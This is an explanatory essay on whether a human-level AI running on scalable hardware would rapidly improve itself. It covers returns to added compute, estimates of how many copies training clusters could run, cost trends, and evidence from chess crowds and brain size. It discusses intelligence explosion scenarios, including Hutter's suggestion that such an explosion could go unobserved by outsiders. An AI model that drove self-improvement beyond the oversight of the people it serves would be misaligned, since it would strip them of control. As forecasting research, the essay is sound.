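# Would a human-level AI on scalable hardware grow rapidly? Logarithmic and linear returns to added compute

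## What is the argument that a human-level AI on scalable hardware would grow rapidly?

Human-level AI means a computer program that can do the intellectual work of a capable person. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about what would happen after someone built one. A person has one brain of fixed size, and raising and training another expert takes decades, whereas a program can be copied in minutes and run on as many computers as its owner can pay for. Some writers therefore expect a short *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Others think a thousand times the hardware would produce only a little more useful thinking, in which case the first human-level program would be remarkable but not much would follow from it quickly.

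The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early version of the argument for rapid growth. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left implicit the repeated process in which a first AI builds a second, which builds a third, with each better at building AIs than the one before.

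Good's argument starts with a machine far above people, while the hardware version starts with one only as good as a person and relies on quantity to surpass human ability. According to *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's reconstruction of Good's reasoning, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed a forerunner of the hardware version in 1985, involving a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers.

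### The four premises

1. Someone builds a system with human-level cognition.
2. The system is *scalable*, so it can use more hardware without a redesign, and the hardware exists.
3. More hardware gives nearly proportionally more useful thought.
4. That thought improves AI or computer hardware, and the improvements produce more thought.

A *node* here means enough hardware to run one copy of the system, and *returns to nodes* means how useful output changes as the owner adds nodes.

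Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In their account, AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, and if running costs are similar to today's, one leading developer's current computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

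That number is relevant to the second premise but doesn't establish the third, because a million researchers won't necessarily get a million times as much done as one. They may repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results.

### Linear, square-root, logarithmic and superlinear returns

With *linear returns*, doubling the nodes doubles the output. Translating a pile of unrelated letters works this way, since each node can take its own letter. With *square-root returns*, doubling the output takes four times the nodes. Averaging is an example, since halving the error takes four times as many independent measurements. With *logarithmic returns*, each doubling of the nodes adds the same amount of output. A chess program that examines every possible line of play must examine roughly thirty times as many positions to see one move further ahead, so its search depth grows only with the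 logarithm of its computing power. With *superlinear returns*, doubling the nodes more than doubles the output.

The table gives the output of N nodes as a multiple of one node's output. The exponent of 1.2 in the top row is only an example.

| Returns | 1 node | 10 nodes | 1,000 nodes | 1,000,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlinear (N to the power 1.2) | 1 | 16 | 4,000 | 16,000,000 |
| Linear (N) | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
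| Square-root (√N) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Logarithmic (1 + log₂ N) | 1 | 4.3 | 11 | 21 |

At ten nodes, logarithmic returns give more output than square-root returns. At a million nodes, square-root returns give about fifty times as much output as logarithmic returns, and linear returns give nearly fifty thousand times as much. Under logarithmic returns, going from 1,000 nodes to a million less than doubles the output.

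The argument for rapid growth still works if "nearly" in the third premise is read loosely. If output grew as N to the power 0.9, a million nodes would do the work of about 250,000, which would still support the argument. Even square-root returns would turn a million nodes into a thousandfold increase. Logarithmic returns, or a ceiling on output, would seriously weaken the argument.

### A jump, or growth that continues

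None of these curves alone implies growth over time. Suppose a company owns one node and switches on 999 more. Its output rises from 1 to 1,000 if returns are linear, or from 1 to 11 if they are logarithmic, and then stays there. Superlinear returns would make the increase larger, but it would still happen only once. To raise output again, the company has to buy more nodes, so growth depends on how fast budgets and chip production expand.

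A single step can still matter a great deal because it raises the amount of thinking done per day. A laboratory that does ten times as much useful thinking per day could make discoveries ten times as fast for as long as it kept the machines on, but the pace would not keep increasing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats faster progress and accelerating progress separately. It argues first that, soon after full automation of AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would make AI progress much faster than today. It then uses a separate model to examine whether progress would accelerate further. Ord likewise distinguishes an explosion from self-improvement that only multiplies the speed of progress, and from self-improvement that soon fizzles out.

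Only the fourth premise can account for continuing growth. In a simplified version of the loop, the copies find a way to run the same system on half the computation, so the existing hardware can hold twice as many copies without anyone buying more chips. Those copies put twice the labour into finding the next improvement and, if returns are near linear, search about twice as fast.

Improvements to chips can also complete the feedback loop, but more slowly. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can use better software in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires manufacturing and construction cycles that take years.

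A closed loop does not guarantee acceleration, and Chalmers gives two examples with very different outcomes. In one, taken from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, computing speed doubles with every two years of work as experienced by the researchers, who are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The second takes one, because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would end this pattern at some point, though perhaps far beyond the human level.

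In the other example, a 10% gain in intelligence lets a machine design a successor only 5% better, which designs one 2.5% better, and so on. This process also continues forever, but the combined gains never take the machines more than about 21% above their starting level. Chalmers calls the assumption that separates the two cases a *proportionality thesis*. It holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. A later section covers the equations of the feedback.

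If the loop only makes the system cheaper to run, it produces more and more labour of the same quality, which Ord calls a labour explosion. Good, by contrast, had in mind machines of greater *capability*, able to do tasks that were previously out of reach. Ord treats the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, because at every stage the automated researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

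### What each kind of sceptic denies

Chalmers discusses several of the oldest objections, which concern the first premise. J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held, on different grounds, that no computing machine can match human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If the brain is a mechanism of some other kind, engineers could in principle build that kind of mechanism. John Searle and Ned Block objected instead that a program might reproduce everything a person does and still have no mind. This hardly matters for growth, since useful research speeds up further research whether or not a mind produced it. The first premise has also become harder to deny outright. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, although writing code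 is only part of cognition.

Scalability can fail even if human-level AI arrives. Chalmers asks whether people will build the first such AI by an *extendible method*, one they can easily improve to produce something more intelligent. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain emulation, the simulation of a brain in a computer, because past a certain point a finer simulation of the same brain is no more intelligent. Emulations could still run faster or in large clusters, so a system may scale in number without becoming more capable. The premise also assumes that the hardware for scaling exists, which someone who expects the first human-level system to need most of its builder's computers will deny.

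Others accept that the AI could be copied many times but doubt how much the copies would achieve. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes this view, which he does not share, as an "intelligence fizzle" in which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli's objection is strongest for problems that need a better mind than any of the copies has.

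Opponents of the fourth premise can grant an enormous jump and deny the explosion. Chan and colleagues, who take the explosion seriously, list four frictions that such a sceptic can appeal to:

- Discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work.
- Research needs computing power for experiments, and data for training, as well as thinkers.
- Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest.
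- Some steps simply take time. Training a leading model can take three months or more.

They judge that automation could overcome these frictions, but admit that the evidence is mixed and partly indirect. A sceptic could also doubt that intelligence and design skill go together, and Chalmers allows that more intelligent systems need not be better designers.

Another kind of sceptic can accept all the premises. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, would not shock the economy because new technology takes decades to spread. That could be true even if progress inside the laboratories were explosive.

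The hardware argument for a fast takeoff needs both the third and fourth premises, which people often treat as one, though either can fail without the other. If returns to nodes are near linear but the loop is weak, the world gets one large jump and then ordinary progress at a higher speed. If returns to nodes are logarithmic but each generation of AI designs a much better one, extra hardware adds little, but Good's explosion could still happen through better machines rather than more of them.

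### Why "human-level" is not a single moment

Today's AI systems do better than most people, and sometimes experts, at some tasks and worse at others that people find easy. Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*. It doesn't fit the first premise, which reads as though AI will reach human level on a particular day.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. They take a model's score on a task, subtract the human average, and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. On a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 points, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, almost two standard deviations above average and near the top 3% of people. On a set of visual puzzles it solved 41% against a human average of 64%, about one standard deviation below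 average and in the bottom 16%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both tests. It was also smoother, with a smaller spread between its two results, though two tests cover very little of what people do. Individual people are uneven as well, which is why Morris and colleagues compare models with groups.

The tasks that matter most for this argument are those of AI research, and AI systems do some of them much better than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, speed up the company's work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share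 rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The low rate is a problem for the loop because improving that code is one way to run more copies on the same chips.

The first premise therefore becomes true gradually, one task at a time, and the fourth premise starts to become true alongside it. Chan and colleagues report that the proportion of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI is already helping to improve AI, well before it equals people at everything. By the time a system matches people at its weakest subjects, it will probably be far better than them at its strongest.

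This makes a sudden arrival out of nowhere less likely, but the whole transition could still be fast. A takeoff report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. A task counts only if enough copies of the AI can run to replace everyone who does it, so the definition depends on hardware as well as capability. The report's simulations give a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over twelve years. Its author guesses that AI would go from matching professionals at practically everything to far surpassing them in less than a year, mainly because full automation would multiply the effort that goes into AI software more than tenfold.

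The timing of the feedback loop depends heavily on the last few tasks that AI can't do. A laboratory whose AI does nine out of ten research tasks still has to wait for people to do the tenth, however many copies it runs. Once AI can do the tenth, none of the copies have to wait, so research could speed up rather abruptly after a long period of gradual progress. But reaching that point could also take years. Toner argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI capabilities will probably stay extremely uneven. The key date for the feedback loop is when people stop being the slowest part of AI research, which could come well before AI matches people at everything or well after it beats them on most tests.

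## How many copies could run when the first human-level system exists?

The second premise is true only if there is enough hardware to run many copies when the first human-level system exists. People who expect a fast takeoff usually point to the computers used to train that system. Training a leading model takes a very large cluster of chips, which can run many copies of the model at once when training ends.

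### Why training takes so much more computation than running one copy

Most of these estimates use language models as their example. These models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model). Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the parameters.

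The bigger difference is in the number of tokens. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens over 100 days. A copy that writes ten words a second, day and night, produces only about 110 million tokens in that time. The training run therefore uses as much computation as roughly 800,000 copies working at that speed.

Model size cancels out of this calculation because a bigger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. But developers generally train bigger models on more tokens, so the number of copies rises with model size. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that a developer with enough compute to train a leading model could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

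### A worked example

Those are copies of a language model, and one copy may do much more or much less than one person. Another way to count is to guess how much computation a human-level mind needs. A common guess is 10¹⁵ operations per second. This is an estimate of what the human brain does, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the run took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that each copy needs 10¹⁵ operations per second. The cluster then performed about 6×10¹⁹ operations per second, enough to run about 58,000 copies.

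Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the computation used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, a leading run at the end of 2026 would use about ten times as much computation as Grok 4's, and its cluster could hold about 580,000 copies. These estimates are extrapolated from the trend, not based on an actual run.

If the system reaches human level only by running a hundred times longer on each task, the smaller cluster can still hold 58,000 copies. But each copy finishes a hundredth as much work, so together they do the work of only 580 people.

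| Assumption about the system | Hardware for a run of 5×10²⁶ operations | Hardware for a run of 5×10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model like GPT-5, writing ten words a second | 7–44 million copies | 70–440 million copies |
| Human-level system at 10¹⁵ operations per second | 58,000 copies | 580,000 copies |
| The same, but thinking 100 times longer per task | work of 580 people | work of 5,800 people |

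The top row uses Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. This row overstates the number of copies, because chips usually spend more of their time waiting for data when they run a model than when they train one. Even so, the rows differ by a factor of at least ten thousand on identical hardware, so the number of copies depends far more on how much computation a human-level system needs than on the exact size of the cluster.

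### Published estimates of the AI workforce

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the size of the AI workforce from the number of tokens OpenAI's computers were already producing, which it put at about 19 trillion a day. It calculated that figure in two ways, one starting from the chips OpenAI used to run models, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, and the other from the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT sent each day.

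Epoch AI then estimated, in two ways, how many tokens match a person's working day. Eight hours of thought at 380 words a minute comes to about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. By that measure, the same output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

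The figure of 7 million workers applies only to tasks that the models could already do. Dividing the same computing power by 10¹⁵ operations per second instead gives about 100,000 workers, or 70 times fewer. (Epoch AI gives the gap as 500-fold, which doesn't match its own figures.) All of these numbers are still large compared with the combined staff of the leading AI laboratories, which Epoch AI roughly estimates at 10,000 people, not all of them researchers.

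A later estimate, in Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), is based on the supply of memory. A model in the middle of a long task has to keep what it has read and written so far in the chip's memory, so a chip can run out of memory before it runs out of computing capacity. Li and Bye took the projected shipments for 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component that limits production of AI chips. They calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or equivalents, that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents (continuously running sessions of a model) that each chip can run at once.

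The estimate was 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Software can work all 168 hours of the week, so Li and Bye equate this to the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The comparison doesn't account for the varying quality of the work.

Those are also worldwide totals, and no single developer owns all the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A developer with a tenth of the chips in Li and Bye's calculation could run about 3 to 17 million agents. This is roughly in line with Chan and colleagues' estimate of at least millions, which also assumes running costs similar to today's.

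### Is the hardware spare?

Most chips that could run the new system are already in use for other work. In Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models and the rest for training and experiments. If OpenAI used all of its computing power to run automated researchers, it could not serve its customers, and the researchers would have no computing power for experiments.

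Demand for computing power is also rising, and Epoch AI expects a shortage soon if current trends continue, particularly for agents that work with a lot of text in memory. A shortage would raise the price of running the best models, so owners would give up more revenue for every copy they kept for their own research.

Developers may well decide that diverting computing power is worth it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. A developer may also not need to divert very much. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, has a leading company using 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. That forecast assumes large gains in efficiency first. In the worked example, the whole of the larger cluster would hold 580,000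 copies, and 6% of it would hold about 35,000, which is still several times the combined staff of the leading laboratories.

Although the hardware isn't really "spare", the premise requires only that its owner can move enough of it to research, and the large developers can do that whenever they choose.

### The first system may be expensive to run

Ord's more serious objection concerns the cost of each copy. For years developers improved their models mainly through bigger training runs, which they pay for once. More recently they have also achieved large improvements by running a model for longer before it answers, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

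If AI systems reach human level this way, the first to do so will probably only just manage it, using about as much thinking time as its owner can afford. It might cost more per hour than a human expert. The cluster that trained it could then do the work of relatively few people, and a huge AI workforce would become possible only once the cost fell.

Forethought concedes that this could happen. If the system needs thousands of seconds of thought to do as much useful work as an expert does in one second, 10 million copies are worth only a few thousand experts. That might double the research workforce of the leading companies, which is useful but far smaller than the jump the hardware argument predicts.

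Epoch AI's figures for current models provide some evidence for Ord's view. According to Stewart, the chips that could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, could run only 30 to 60 million on Anthropic's more capable Claude Fable 5, at least thirty times fewer.

However, models have so far been cheap on the tasks they can do. Epoch AI estimates that a software problem that takes an engineer an hour, at a cost of $50 to $100, would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. If the last tasks to fall to AI follow the same pattern, the first human-level system would be cheaper than a person. But the comparison leaves out every task GPT-5 failed at, some of which might have been possible with vastly more thinking, so it's a weak guide to what the hardest research work will cost when a model can first do it.

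### How long would a shortage of copies last?

Ord's argument is about the time when the first human-level system exists, and the cost of a fixed level of performance has been falling very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score over time on five tests of science, mathematics and games. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

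That is an extreme case. On average the price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Suppose the first human-level system costs a hundred times too much for its owner to run many copies. The price would fall a hundredfold in about 21 months at the average rate, or 13 months at the early rate.

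The computation needed may fall more slowly than the price. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance and lose it when competitors catch up, which lowers the price without allowing more copies to run. Cheaper chips also lower the price without reducing the computation needed. Forethought estimates that software improvements alone double efficiency about every six months, so a hundredfold improvement would take more than three years. It's also unclear how well prices on test questions predict the cost of research projects that last for weeks.

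Meanwhile, Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. Some developers' computing power has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

The capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than raw computing power. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents need memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic, and newer chips have improved in all three. In Nvidia's own tests, a GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once and the older H200 ran 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*.

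The effects of these trends multiply. In the least favourable case in the worked example, the whole cluster does the work of 580 people. If software becomes four times as efficient and the owner's chips increase 3.3-fold over the next year, the same system will then do the work of about 7,700 people.

A calculation from prices and budgets gives a higher number. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Four times the money at a thirteenth of the price buys 52 times as much work, about as much as 30,000 people do.

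This growth comes from larger budgets, more chip factories and the kind of software research developers already do, so none of it depends on the new system improving itself. It could slow down, since memory is scarce and data centres take time to build. But if the trends held for two years, the owner would have the equivalent of about 100,000 workers, even by the slower calculation.

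## Can many copies, or a faster copy, replace a better mind?

Hardware that can run 1,000 copies of an AI might instead run ten copies at 100 times the speed, or a single system that is much larger or thinks for much longer about each problem. These options are useful for different things, though estimates of the AI workforce often count them as the same amount of labour.

More copies can do more tasks at once, which suits work that splits into separate pieces, but a thousand copies may still fail at a problem that one copy can't solve. Faster copies finish a long chain of steps sooner, even when each step depends on the one before, but they still have to wait for things that don't speed up with them, such as laboratory experiments. A larger or deeper-thinking mind might solve problems that the original never would, but it's much harder to predict how much the extra hardware would improve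 the mind.

### Faster thought and better thought

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a *speed explosion*, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an *intelligence explosion*, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. Hutter, a computer scientist, imagines a society of software people in a virtual world and asks what they would do with more computing power.

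If the extra computing power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they notice nothing, because their thoughts still keep pace with their world. If they have a window onto the outside, they see the people there slow down but not become less intelligent. If the extra power instead adds inhabitants, each one is as intelligent as before, but the larger society may produce more inventions per year. One could regard the whole society as a single, more intelligent being, much as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. Hutter doubts that adding individuals would keep raising this collective intelligence indefinitely, and sees no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and its quality.

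If only the inhabitants speed up, they have more time to think about each observation, so they should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information.

For a while, people outside the virtual world could record events in it and study them in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow as well. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so a very advanced society might look like noise to outsiders. An intelligence explosion could therefore go unobserved, because outsiders couldn't make sense of it and life would feel normal to those inside.

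For the hardware argument, calendar time matters more than subjective time. A research team that thinks 100 times faster does a century of thinking in a year, even if the year feels like a century to the team. Hutter accepts that, per unit of real time, a faster agent makes more intelligent decisions.

The boundary between speed and quality also depends on the program. Many AI programs give better answers the longer they run, so extra speed makes them more capable within a fixed time, but others stop improving. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, and extra thinking doesn't help once a player has learned it. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no real computer could come close to calculating it, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Hutter thinks people are probably a long way below the upper limit of intelligence in the real world, but can't rule out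 that they are near it.

### A thousand students and one outstanding researcher

Tadepalli uses the objection about first-year students against a standard economic model of research, which adds all researchers into one total and gives better researchers more weight. In that model, enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead uses a model in which extra copies help only with tasks AI can already do.

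The students could fail because none of them would ever have the right idea, or because one of them might have it, by luck or unusual talent, and the others might not recognise it. A large enough group will produce some very good ideas by chance, so if anyone can easily check an answer, as with a computer program that either passes its tests or doesn't, the group only has to keep trying. Choosing a research direction is harder, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

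A chess game from 1999 is a partial test of this question. Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team voted on each move, typically casting about 5,000 votes. Four young chess stars recommended moves, and team members discussed the game on a forum and used chess computers. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

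The team's organisation seems to have mattered more than its size. In 1996 another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an internet crowd that voted on its moves, so the organisers recruited the advisers to prevent a repeat. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected everyone's analysis into a single tree of possible moves. Stronger players, including Russian grandmasters, began sending her their ideas. The crowd chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

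The World Team lost because it chose badly among the moves its advisers had found. Later computer analysis proved that after 50 moves the team could still have drawn. It made its losing mistake on the 54th move, when the voters followed Krush, although the other three advisers had all recommended moves that would have held the draw.

Yudkowsky notes that the World Team's five thousand players, with very roughly 10¹⁸ synapses (the connections between neurons) among them, lost to Kasparov, who had 10¹⁴. But he also points out that Kasparov was reading the team's forum during the game, which weakens the evidence substantially.

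A crowd can do better than that. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* describes a 2025 game in which the crowd, with five coaches, drew against the world number one. The crowd nearly lost early on, when 35% of voters chose a fifth move that would have given away a piece. That move fell only 700 votes short of being played. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* reports that a crowd of about 70,000 had lost to the former world champion Viswanathan Anand the year before. The opponents, rules and coaching differed between these games, so comparing them can't show how much the extra players helped.

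These games show that a well-organised group can come close to the best individual, but that adding thousands of weaker players doesn't reliably take the group any further. None of the games pitted beginners alone against a master, because strong players guided the crowds of 1999 and 2025.

Copies of an AI would have one advantage over any human crowd. As Yudkowsky notes, the World Team couldn't copy its best player's skill into everyone else, whereas an AI's owner can run every copy from the best version available. A million copies of a system as good as Radford would therefore avoid Tadepalli's objection, but the objection still applies to a million copies of a student-level system and to problems too hard for even the best researchers.

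### Would more researchers or faster ones help more?

Yudkowsky thinks adding scientists speeds up scientific progress very little, and his case for a fast takeoff doesn't rely on the record of human science. The number of scientists has grown enormously, yet as far as he can tell, progress was no faster from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970. He admits that this is an outsider's impression of many fields.

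The implications for AI depend on the cause. If problems have become harder, or each major discovery has to wait for an earlier one, copies of an AI would face the same difficulty. But the cause could also be human. Established scientists may resist new ideas until they retire, and every new researcher needs many years of schooling and has to explain each idea to colleagues in words. Yudkowsky also suggests, without much confidence, that any organisation has room for only a few people who feel responsible for important work, and that the others stop trying. He finds the human explanations more plausible, and copies of an AI would escape many of those problems.

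If discoveries mostly have to happen in order, it would be better to use hardware to run a mind faster than to run more copies of it. Yudkowsky's example is that nobody could have invented jet planes at the same time as the internal combustion engine. The chipmaker Intel chose not to hire twice as many researchers and produce new chips twice as fast, and he thinks this shows that it expects its most valuable discoveries to build on current ones.

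Computers could carry out such chains of steps far faster than people. A neuron fires about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about 100 steps in a row, though billions of neurons may work at the same time. An ordinary processor from 2013 could do about 10¹⁴ steps in a row in a day.

However, fast thinkers may end up waiting for equipment. Yudkowsky writes that doubling the speed of every astronomer would just make them more frustrated about telescope time. Mathematics is at the other extreme, because mathematicians need little except time to think. As a rough test for fields in between, he suggests that if a laboratory closes at night so its staff can sleep, their thinking must be limiting it more than its instruments are.

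AI research gives a mixed result on that test. Computing time is scarce, and chips can keep running overnight after the researchers go home. Faster AI researchers could plan experiments and write code much sooner, but they would still have to wait for training runs. Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect faster hardware to be a major continuing cause of an intelligence explosion, and he expects better algorithms to matter more.

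### What brain size suggests about larger minds

The human brain is the best-known example of a larger mind outperforming smaller ones. People have about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons elsewhere. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* calls it a "linearly scaled-up primate brain" in terms of neuron numbers, and suggests that human cognitive ability might simply reflect the greater number.

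If that is right, roughly tripling the hardware was enough to get from an ape to a human, which is encouraging for anyone planning to build larger AI systems. But counting neurons shows little about how they are connected. The prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. Researchers disagree about whether that area grew disproportionately. *A Brain for Speech* concludes that it grew together with other higher-order areas.

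Yudkowsky believes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better brain "algorithms" rather than size. He argues that if enlarging an ape's brain were enough, evolution would have done it much faster, since natural selection can change an organ's size quickly.

He still takes brain size as evidence that extra hardware was valuable. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking had little value, the brain should have evolved to be smaller and use less energy. Instead brains grew, so at least some algorithmic improvements must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Similarly, cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

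Yudkowsky concludes from this that greater intelligence does not always require exponentially more hardware. The evidence rules out the most pessimistic theories, such as one in which going from ape to human intelligence required a brain a hundred times larger. But it covers too small a range to distinguish linear from logarithmic returns. Four nodes give four times one node's output under linear returns and three times under logarithmic returns, and nobody can measure the difference between ape and human thought that precisely.

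Yudkowsky also sets out another explanation for the human advantage before replying to it. People are far more numerous than chimpanzees, and with speech and writing they can build on what others learned centuries ago. No single person discovered electricity and worked out how to use it. If most of the human advantage came from this *cumulative culture*, it was largely a one-time gain, and we shouldn't expect another gain of the same size just from making an AI larger.

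Yudkowsky replies that culture needs capable individuals. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that people have already gained most of the benefit of sharing knowledge. The printing press brought large gains long after the invention of writing, and AI systems that could copy complete skills to each other might gain even more.

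If the cultural explanation is right, running many copies that share what they learn would be better than building one larger mind. But a model trained on a large amount of human writing starts with much of what human culture has accumulated, so its copies would gain only from what they discovered themselves.

Differences between people suggest that a better mind need not be a much larger one. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann achieved far more than twice as much as an average person without a brain twice the size. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues similarly that Albert Einstein reasoned only somewhat better than other leading physicists but discovered far more. On this view, small improvements to an AI near genius level could produce large jumps in what it achieves. One reader of that essay objected that whoever is slightly ahead of everyone else will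 make the next discoveries first, whatever their absolute ability. Einstein's record may therefore exaggerate how much better his mind was.

### How much quality does ten times the compute buy?

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to put numbers on all three uses at once. *Effective compute* is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. For AI that already matches top human experts, Greenblatt guesses that ten times the effective compute would buy this combination:

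- three times as many copies
- each running 1.25 times as fast
- each better by about 1.2 standard deviations of human skill in a profession.

A standard deviation measures how widely ability varies. In a profession of two million people, someone four standard deviations above average would rank about 63rd, and someone five above would be slightly better than the best person. A gain of 1.2 standard deviations would therefore take a system from 63rd place to a little above the best person.

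Greenblatt's first evidence for this figure is exam results. GPT-4, which used perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT (a university entrance test), 1.2 higher on a law school test and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam. Later OpenAI models showed similar gains. Scores on competitive programming and mathematics rose by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt assumes a similar ratio for the earlier step.

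Comparing human brain sizes suggests a larger gain. People whose brains are 12% larger than average score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. Extending that relationship to a brain ten times the size gives a gain of six standard deviations, or about three under different assumptions about how brain size corresponds to training compute. Greenblatt gives this comparison little weight, partly because factors such as age and genes may affect both brain size and IQ.

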